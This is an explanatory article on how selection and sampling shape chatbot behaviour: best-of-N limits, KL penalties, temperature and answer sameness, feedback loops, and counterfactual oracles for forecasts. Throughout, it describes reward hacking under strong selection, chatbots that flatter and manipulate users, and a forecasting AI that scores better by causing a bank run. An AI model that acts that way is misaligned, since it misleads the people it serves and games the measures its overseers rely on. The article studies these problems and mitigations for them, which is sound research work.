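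The ceiling is useful only when N is small. If the language model gives harmful answers to a request 0.1% of the time, best-of-4 gives them at most 0.4% of the time. With N = 1,000, the figure could reach 63%. As with quantilizers, the factor compounds over a conversation. Under best-of-4, it reaches 4²⁰, or about a trillion, after 20 replies.

Training on the winning answers can remove the protection. Han and colleagues used best-of-4 repeatedly during training. If a company draws each round's answers from the model it has just trained, five rounds of best-of-4 can make an answer up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely as at the start. Even one round can exceed the fourfold ceiling, because a model may generalize from the winning answers instead of copying them.

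*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides a possible example. El and Zou had Qwen3-8B write pairs of social media posts about news articles, let simulated readers choose between them, and trained the model on the winners. Before training, 1.66% of posts contained disinformation, and choosing one post from each pair could at most double that share. After training, the share was 3.97%, although with about 1,000 test articles, the excess over double could be due to chance. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama-3.1-8B's posts from 7.78% to 6.64%.

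### What a KL penalty allows

Companies more often change the model itself, using a penalty to keep it close to the original. Training then maximizes

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

where a larger β keeps the model closer. The best solution is the tilted policy described earlier, with β in place of T. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.84 for N = 16. Earlier researchers had treated this formula as exact.

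But a limit on KL divergence does not cap the largest ratio. Best-of-16 returns a one-in-a-million answer at most 16 times in a million, while another policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 could return it about 16% of the time. KL-penalized training would produce the second policy if the reward model overrated that answer by about 12β and scored all the others equally.

Training usually also averages the divergence over requests. A chatbot could have a divergence of 5 with the most vulnerable 2% of users and zero with everyone else, for an average of 0.1. The kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found would therefore barely raise the penalty. The best-of-N ceiling, however, applies to each user's request separately.

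*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization through a model's weights, selection, and prompts (the written instructions a model receives). Wahi worked through an example with five possible answers and ran no new experiments on language models. In one version, the scoring error affects a rare answer that the model gives 0.5% of the time. Its true quality is 0.1, but it gets the top score of 1. In the other version, the error affects a common answer that the model gives half the time. Its true quality is 0, but it gets the highest score, 0.9. The table shows results calculated from Wahi's numbers for several values of N and for a weak KL penalty.

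| Method | Chance of the rare bad answer | Average true quality, error in the rare answer | Average true quality, error in the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no selection | 0.5% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.0% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-8 | 3.9% | 0.68 | Below 0.01 |
| Best-of-16 | 7.7% | 0.63 | Below 0.01 |
| Best-of-64 | 27% | 0.35 | Below 0.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 33% | 0.40 | 0.09 |

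When the error is in the rare answer, a small N doubles the true quality and keeps the bad answer uncommon, while the KL penalty makes that answer 67 times as likely. Even best-of-4 is disastrous when the error is in the common answer, because four times 50% is more than 100% and the ceiling therefore has no effect. Flattery may be closer to the second case, since a chatbot that already agrees with its users much of the time gives the reward model many flattering answers to choose from.

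Changing the prompt doesn't limit how much the answers can change either, since one short instruction can alter all of them. In a case Wahi reported earlier, an edited prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit worked by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at finding defects. But people can at least read a prompt and undo a change to it.

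### When more candidates make the answer worse

In Wahi's example, true quality rises until N = 8 and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be an answer that the reward model overrates.

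They prove that, under certain conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection grows stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for imperfect reward models that never cause a decline.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a related reason for caution about large N. Its bound on the loss from best-of-N multiplies the reward model's error by N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes the damage to answers that the reward model overrates and the language model rarely produces, which tend to appear only when N is large.

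Khalaf and colleagues tested two ways of softening the selection:

- **Soft best-of-N** draws N answers and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.
- **Best-of-Poisson** draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest scorer.

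Both keep a ceiling. For soft best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, the most that any answer's probability can grow is a factor of

N × e^λ / (N − 1 + e^λ).

With N = 50 and λ = 2, the ceiling is 6.6 instead of 50. For Best-of-Poisson, the ceiling is the average number of draws, μ + 1.

Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the best possible policy under a KL penalty if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A company can ensure this by replacing each raw score with its rank. If no single answer is very common, a KL penalty applied to ranks also has a ceiling of about 1/β when β is small. Much of the danger in the previous examples therefore comes from raw scores, which let one badly overrated answer score far above the rest.

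### How much softer selection recovers

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to generate 60,000 answers to a single summarization request. They made the proxy agree with true quality except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward.

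A more realistic experiment used 800 requests with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model stood in for true quality, and much smaller ones, trained on its preferences, served as proxies. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-N reached the peak and avoided the decline. The other two methods did the same when Khalaf and colleagues chose the number of draws well. The benefit thus comes mainly from selecting less strongly, and a company could get most of it by lowering N. Where the proxy was always at odds with true quality, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

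Finding the right setting requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning program, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one answer with a known outcome for each request. Its cautious rule estimates how much each N improves on a single draw, subtracts a margin for uncertainty and picks the N with the largest remaining gain. If no N has a positive gain, it uses a single draw.

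In tests of the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, sampling more answers kept raising the reward model's score after accuracy had begun to fall. The rule's guarantee covers only the outcome the company measures. Schweisthal and colleagues list click-through rates and human preferences among the possible outcomes, and with either one the rule would treat successful flattery as an improvement.

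### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A company can also try to detect the reward model's mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the answer's score. The chatbot then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score, with no extra randomness.

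They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the network only on GSM8K, so the harder math problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard tested it on material outside its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N / 512 | MATH-500, best N / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N / 512 |
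|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and achieved higher accuracy than the reward model did at its best N. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, softer random selection only brought performance back to its peak. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so using its scores hurt performance. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty favored a short answer in the required format over a long one that was wrong and ignored the format.

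The penalty and the ceiling protect against different errors. A small N limits how often any rare answer can be chosen, even if nobody recognizes what is wrong with it. The penalty allows a much larger N, which makes the ceiling too high to offer much protection, but the penalty works only if bad answers look unusual. Flattery often looks ordinary. If a company trains the network on answers from a chatbot that already flatters its users, a frank correction could receive a larger penalty than flattery.

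### From scoring errors to pressure on users

Most of these selection experiments measure a reward model's errors by checking math answers or consulting a better reward model. They are good evidence that strong selection exploits such errors, but none tested whether people's beliefs or habits changed less when their chatbot chose among fewer answers. The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) could be adapted to test this. They measured changes in participants' beliefs and behavior after conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

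A company would also have to choose the reference distribution for the ceiling. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. If a company draws its N answers after adding the profile, the reference distribution already includes this increase. Drawing them without the profile would avoid the problem, but the answers would be less useful to people who want the chatbot to remember their circumstances.

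Users' judgment is a weak backup. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on problems with a highly agreeable chatbot mostly did not notice how its agreeableness affected its answers, and some blamed their own questions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a three-week study in which agreeable chatbots affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives, but cautions that research has not yet established a complete feedback loop.

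Making flattery rarer may not reduce its influence in proportion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models perfectly rational users who know that the chatbot may be choosing its replies to please them. These users fell into false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting ones, but some still did. The informed users quickly grew skeptical of a chatbot that flattered them too much, so a lower N that makes flattery occasional rather than constant could make the flattery harder for them to detect.

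## Sampling temperature and the sameness of chatbot answers

Drawing fewer candidate answers limits how strongly a reward model can steer a chatbot. Randomness also enters earlier, when the language model draws each word, and the temperature setting controls how much. A higher temperature might weaken a different feedback loop, in which millions of people get similar answers from similar models and then write the text that trains the next models. In tests so far, a higher temperature adds some variety, but rewording the question often adds more and causes less damage.

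### How temperature works

A language model gives each possible next word a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of word i is

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible words. This is the same as raising each word's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Temperature 2 replaces these with their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The first word is now three times as likely as the second, down from nine times. As the temperature approaches zero, the first word's probability approaches 1, and as the temperature grows, both probabilities approach one half.

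Raising the temperature therefore moves the model toward a reference distribution in which every word in its vocabulary is equally likely. This is a poor reference, because most words make no sense at any given point in a sentence. Suppose one sensible word has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 senseless words share the other 0.1% equally. The last column of the table shows how quickly the senseless words together become more likely than the sensible one as the temperature rises.

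| Temperature | Likelier of two words (90% at T = 1) | 100,000 senseless words combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 32% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |

Real models spread the leftover probability less evenly, so the damage comes more slowly. Many systems also discard the least likely words before each draw. One common rule, top-p, keeps only the most likely words that together reach a set probability, such as 90%. This removes much of the nonsense and some rare but good ideas.

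### The loop between chatbots and their users

Variety of wording, variety of ideas and variety between users are easy to confuse. Two answers can express the same idea in different words. A chatbot can also give each person varied ideas while drawing on the same small set for everyone. Conversely, if it always compares time to a river for one user and to a thief for another, the two users get different answers, but neither sees any variety.

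People do adopt ideas from chatbots. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) describes an experiment in which 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Those who first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o wrote metaphors that were more alike than those of people who worked alone. Other participants thought of their own metaphors and got AI help only with explaining them. Their ideas stayed about as varied as those of people without AI, but their explanations became more similar in style. Independent raters found the metaphors written with AI suggestions more fitting and better explained, so individuals have a reason to use the suggestions even if the group's ideas become less varied.

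Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this kind of influence can lock false beliefs in place. In their model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates, and each person then combines the chatbot's estimate with their own data. People don't realize that the chatbot's estimate already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

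Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. Each trip from the people to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of an old belief by

n × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is above 1, old errors gain weight faster than new measurements correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false value. Otherwise, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 each put the group exactly at the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, so a large group won't necessarily lock in. Since only trust and the number of people determine whether a group crosses the threshold, randomizing the chatbot's answers would help only if it made people trust them less.

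Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. Other events could have coincided with the updates, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage.

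They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. The agents' opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. This is weak evidence about people, because the same small language model played the authority and every agent, and the agents followed instructions about how much to trust the authority.

### When random sampling still leads to one winner

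A model can lock in even if it draws every output at random. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a model generates several outputs, users pick their favorites and the company trains the next model on those picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift toward the model's average output.

Suppose a model writes river metaphors and thief metaphors equally often. Users see two at a time, and when they see one of each, they pick the river 60% of the time. If p is the current share of rivers, the next model's share is

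p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

Even if users' tastes stay the same, the share rises from 50% to 55% in the first round, to 89% after ten rounds and to 99% after 20. As in the patrol urn and the drifting recommender models, the random draw doesn't help because the loop changes the probabilities.

Wei and colleagues prove that a model trained only on users' picks can end up forever producing a single output, which can be any output that starts with a large enough advantage. They tested this with an image generator that drew ten kinds of subject. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when users initially preferred them.

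Adding enough data from outside the loop leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. With 90% real images in each round of training, the ten subjects stayed close to equal. In the metaphor example, if half of the training data is a fixed, even mix of river and thief metaphors, the share of river metaphors settles at 55%.

Wei and colleagues did not test temperature, but the example suggests that it could help here. If the company generates each round's candidates at temperature 2, the flattening keeps pulling the mix back toward even, and rivers again settle at about 55% of the outputs. At temperature 1.1, they settle at about 90%. However, the example has only two options, both good. Flattening a real chatbot's word probabilities would also put more errors into the outputs users choose from, and the next model could learn any errors that users miss.

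### Similar authors with a varied vocabulary

Temperature does less to keep people's writing styles different from one another. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model wording, not ideas. They describe a style by how often it uses features such as particular words and sentence structures. If authors give weight λ to the chatbot's style, each author settles at

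(1 − λ) × (own preferred style) + λ × (chatbot's style).

With λ = 0.8, the differences between authors shrink to a fifth of the differences between their preferred styles. If all authors have the same λ, retraining the chatbot on their writing changes their shared style but leaves those differences the same size. A higher temperature would also change the chatbot's style but not this ratio. Each author might use a wider range of words, but the range would widen in the same way for all of them.

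Personalization works better in this model. If each author has a separate chatbot that gets half of its feedback from that author and half from everyone, the differences shrink only to a third. If each chatbot learns from its own author alone, the differences don't shrink at all.

The model also explains why authors might conform more than is good for the group. Each author benefits from clear, standard prose but ignores the loss to others, who then have fewer distinctive styles to contrast with their own. Thejaswi and colleagues support their results with simulations, not data on real authors.

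### Political sorting and shuffled feedback

Feedback can also make chatbots differ more from one another. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people choose chatbots that fit their politics, each chatbot learns from its own audience, and the growing differences divide the audiences further. The paper draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers.

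To test the learning step, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of this may be due to chance in training, because there was no comparison pair trained on identical feedback. But the differences leaned in the expected political direction in all 15 runs.

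A simulation then combined the two steps, with 5,000 users choosing among four models. Small initial differences between the models grew, and their audiences became more politically divided. In one version, users still chose models by political fit, but the simulation randomly reassigned their feedback among the models before each update. This largely kept the differences from growing.

Here randomness interrupts the loop by breaking the link between a model and its own audience, so the answers themselves don't have to be more random. Pooling everyone's feedback has a similar effect. With a smaller model and one training run per setting, the two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions with separate feedback, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did.

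Shuffling feedback among models makes them more alike, which reduces variety for people who use several. It would also do nothing about a shift that affects all users at once, like the drift toward river metaphors. Shuffling between rival companies would require them to share feedback, although a company with several chatbots could shuffle among its own.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Researchers disagree about how alike chatbot answers already are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper also tested min-p, a word-sampling method designed to increase variety. Even with min-p, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same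 question had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that the numerical representations of their meaning point in the same direction. The paper concluded that developers need to change how they train models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute each of these points. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers supplied by the original team, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant comparison and many rarer ones, instead of two clusters.

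The correction doesn't make the answers look much more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. Much of the tail in their own data came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per answer. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, lower than the 2 that an even split between the river and weaver clusters would give. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

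Schaeffer and colleagues make a stronger objection to the similarity scores. The original paper compared its scores with a baseline of about 0.11, the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. But answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original figure of 61.2% is still two to three times that share, so some real sameness remains, but less than the original comparison implied.

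They also object that a failure of min-p doesn't show that only retraining can help. A reanalysis of data from its inventors had found no evidence that min-p increases variety in the first place.

Neither paper compared the models with people. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did, without using similarity scores. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Even models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree with each other. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

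This is good evidence that models, including those released in 2026, make similar simple choices, but it doesn't show how alike their longer answers are. Word frequency alone doesn't explain which words the models converged on, since the favorite was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

### What a higher temperature adds

The two-word formula may explain why raising the temperature does not easily undo concentration this strong. If a model names an oak 95% of the time and five other trees 1% of the time each, it still names an oak 66% of the time at temperature 2.

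Dong and Yakura compared people's metaphors with those of models that played people with the same backgrounds. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a lower score means more variety. People who wrote alone scored about 0.40 to 0.42, and those who used AI suggestions about 0.45 to 0.46. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, the models' scores fell but leveled off around 0.50, which is less varied than any of the human groups.

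Only GPT-4o mini at temperature 2 got past this level, but 14.3% of its words were gibberish, and over a quarter of its answers broke the required format. None of the simulated sets combined variety and fluency as well as people's metaphors did. The tests at temperatures above 1 covered only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and Qwen3.5-27b, so they are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, many of which don't let users raise the temperature that far.

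Temperature looks more useful in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026), which focuses on overlap between users. Azad and Baten compared samples from three models with the work of unaided people on short stories, advertising slogans and new uses for everyday objects. They divided the variety of a model's answers by the variety of people's, so a score of 1 means parity. All nine combinations of model and task scored below 1. Going from the lowest to the highest temperature tested raised the score in all nine, and the rise was steady in six.

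Asking the model to write as people with different personalities raised the score in eight of the nine. GPT-5.4's score for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93, close to parity. The scores depend heavily on whether general similarity or distinct ideas are being measured. For new uses of objects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 on general similarity but 0.72 when Azad and Baten counted only how often two answers contained the same underlying idea. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from how the model expressed its ideas.

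In a study by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the request clearly produced more varied text and probably made the most common idea less frequent, but there was little evidence that it produced many new ideas. They tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five raised the study's measures of variety across 12 topics and 15 models. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, though the labeling model could classify fewer of them. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

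Another option is to have a model reason in a different language before it answers in English. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, kept the temperature at 0.6 and drew 15 answers to each question. With Qwen3-8B, the average number of distinct answers rose from 4.3 to 5.4, while a quality score out of 100 fell by about one point. Mixing several languages also covered a wider range of cultural values than raising the temperature did. Switching languages uses differences the model has already learned, whereas a high temperature makes all unlikely words more probable, including those that don't lead to a new idea.

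### When the chatbot remembers the user

A chatbot's memory can narrow what a single user sees. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tests from preferences people had expressed in real conversations. Each test asked an open-ended question in the same category as the preference but for a different purpose. For example, a chatbot might remember that a user writes one kind of program in Python and then have to suggest a language for an unrelated project. The user might still want Python, but other answers would be just as reasonable.

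Tan and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from six models, with five ways of storing and retrieving memories. They grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user and used entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread across the groups. With memory, entropy was 34.7% lower on average than when the model could read the full conversation history. All ten answers fell into one group in about 34% of cases with memory, compared with 9.5% with the full history and 6% with no history.

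The full conversation history did not reduce variety on average, so the narrowing seems to come from how memory systems select and summarize information about a person. A short note that someone likes Python probably has more influence than the same remark buried in dozens of conversations.

Tan and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 2 on one model, GLM-5.3-flash. Variety rose at first, but going above 1 added little, and all five memory systems still gave less varied answers than both the full-history and no-history versions. Memory's effect is hard to undo this way. For example, if memory raises the probability of one of two answers from 60% to 95% at temperature 1, a temperature of 2 lowers it only to 81%, and getting back to 60% would take a temperature of about 7.

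Having a model rephrase the question in ten ways and drawing one answer to each version increased variety more than instructing it to be diverse, which had little effect. Even combining the two did not close the gap. Turning memory off for open-ended questions would be a more direct remedy, though it would remove help some users want.

This narrowing could become a feedback loop if people choose from the answers they see and the chatbot then remembers those choices. The tests used fixed histories, so they don't show whether that happens. They also measured variety within the answers given to one user. Memory could make answers differ more between users while narrowing the range each user sees. Similarly, in the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, personalized chatbots preserve different writing styles.

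### Errors, inconsistency and auditing

Temperature affects every word, including those where only one choice is correct. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and at temperature 1 the model chooses correctly at each step with probability 0.99. It completes the calculation correctly 82% of the time. At temperature 2, the probability of choosing correctly at each step falls to 0.91, and the chance of a correct result falls to 15%, unless the model notices and fixes its mistakes.

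Random answers are also inconsistent. If a chatbot gives one of two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, two people who ask the same question get the same answer 82% of the time. At temperature 2, that falls to 62.5%. The inconsistency is harmless if they want a metaphor, but it could do harm if they are asking about a drug dose or a legal deadline, because neither would know which answer to trust. A company could limit the harm by using a high temperature only for open-ended requests, though many requests mix facts with matters of taste.

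Auditors face a related problem, because a single answer reveals little about a random system. Suppose a chatbot recommends a loan to 20% of users with one profile and 10% of users with another. Auditors need about 200 answers for each profile to detect the difference reliably. If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same request, they would need only one answer for each exact request.

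Outsiders often don't know how much randomness went into a model's answers. Parikh warns that companies don't apply the requested temperature uniformly, and Tan and colleagues could not adjust it on some of the models they tested. Temperature can also change how different one model looks from the rest. Phi-4 had the most unusual answers in Parikh's census, but much of that originality came from random sampling. When it always chose the most likely word, its answers became about four times as likely, measured against the other models' answers.

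Testing only at temperature zero would take less computation but could miss rare harmful answers, as Angell and colleagues found when they drew thousands of answers to each request. A company could instead record the random numbers behind each answer, along with the exact model and settings, so that auditors could reproduce the answer. That would help them investigate a complaint, but they would still need to sample many answers to estimate how common the problem was.

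### Can unpredictable replies be habit-forming?

Randomness might even make chatbots more addictive. Shen and Yoon (2025), in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, argue that replies that vary from one attempt to the next can encourage compulsive use, much like the variable rewards of gambling. A slot machine pays out unpredictably, so the next play might always win. Similarly, a user who is unhappy with an answer can ask for another and hope it will be better.

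Laboratory research supports part of this argument. Since B. F. Skinner's experiments in the mid-20th century, psychologists have found that animals respond quickly and persistently when a reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses. A button that produces a new answer to the same question creates a similar pattern if some of the answers are much more satisfying than others.

But rewards vary only if some answers are more valuable to the user than others. Ten differently worded replies with the same content give a user little reason to keep trying, and the MemBubble tests found many such cases. People also ask for another answer because the first one was wrong or unhelpful, which could look compulsive in usage data. And a chatbot that reliably flatters its users might keep them coming back without any randomness.

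A randomized trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving people answers of the same average quality at different temperatures. The comparison with gambling would be much more convincing if people at the higher temperature requested more new answers and found it harder to stop, even for questions they had already resolved. If the effect is real, a company could still offer variety, with less of the appeal of gambling, by showing several different answers at once.

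## Forecasts that are withheld at random

Raising a chatbot's temperature makes its answers more random, but another proposal leaves the answer unchanged and randomizes whether anyone gets to read it. It is meant for forecasts that change the events they describe, and aims to ensure that a forecasting system gains nothing by influencing its readers. Such forecasts are common. They occur whenever a model makes predictions about people, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of research on the subject.

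### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

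A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify, because each makes the last term zero. The newspaper could therefore publish a forecast that calms its readers or one that alarms them, and either could be correct.

Suppose the company trains the AI to minimize its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best average score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. The table shows what happens when the forecast can affect the outcome.

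| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% gets the best score, but it overstates the danger and increases it more than any other forecast would. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so the AI can score better by making a run almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, forecasts between 0% and 100% that get the best score are almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with a similar score, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

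Economists have long debated whether public forecasts can be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when people do the opposite of what it predicts. The algorithm may have to randomize its forecasts. Suppose a road jams exactly when the published chance of a jam is below 50%. No single number is right, but publishing 49% on a randomly chosen half of days and 51% on the others gives an average forecast of 50%, and the road jams half the time. This kind of randomization does not limit the forecast's influence. Perdomo also warns that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

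### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows:

1. The system answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. With a small probability ε, a random draw erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automated program then waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
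3. Otherwise, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Let F be the true value, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule. Let I equal 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

and its average is ε times the average score on erased occasions. On those occasions nobody has read o, so a different answer would change the score but not F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

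Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run if no forecast appears. When the forecast is erased, an answer of 100% has an expected squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for an answer of 20%. The 100% forecast would cause a panic whenever it isn't erased, but that panic doesn't improve the system's score. The size of ε doesn't affect which answer is best, because it multiplies every answer's expected score equally.

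The random draw removes the counterfactual oracle's reward for steering readers, but its forecasts can still influence events, because at ε = 1% people read 99% of them. Publishing the 20% forecast, for example, would change the chance of a run to about 16%. Unlike a quantilizer, the oracle also does not limit harmful outputs.

The design also depends on the scoring program, which has to be safe from tampering and can score only questions with a measurable outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer was erased before anyone read it.

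### A version without rewards

The same idea works for a system that only learns to continue a sequence of observations. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds a special marker to the sequence each time the operator erases a prediction. The system always predicts the next observation as if the marker had just appeared. If no information about the erased prediction leaks out, the observations that follow a marker don't depend on it, so the system learns what happens when nobody reads its prediction.

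Asking for the prediction both with and without the marker shows how much influence the forecast could have. In the bank example, the system might predict 20% with the marker and 90% without it. The newspaper could tell from that gap that publication could cause a run. A small gap does not rule out that risk, because the system might have given the calm self-consistent forecast of 10% when an alarming one was also possible.

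### What a 1% erasure rate costs

At an erasure rate of 1%, a system that receives 10,000 questions withholds about 100 answers and gains about 100 training examples. At 10%, both figures rise to about 1,000. Each example requires one withheld answer whatever the rate, so the rate mainly determines how quickly the system learns. At 1%, a system that needs 1,000 examples would have to take about 100,000 questions, and someone who asks one question a day would supply fewer than four examples a year.

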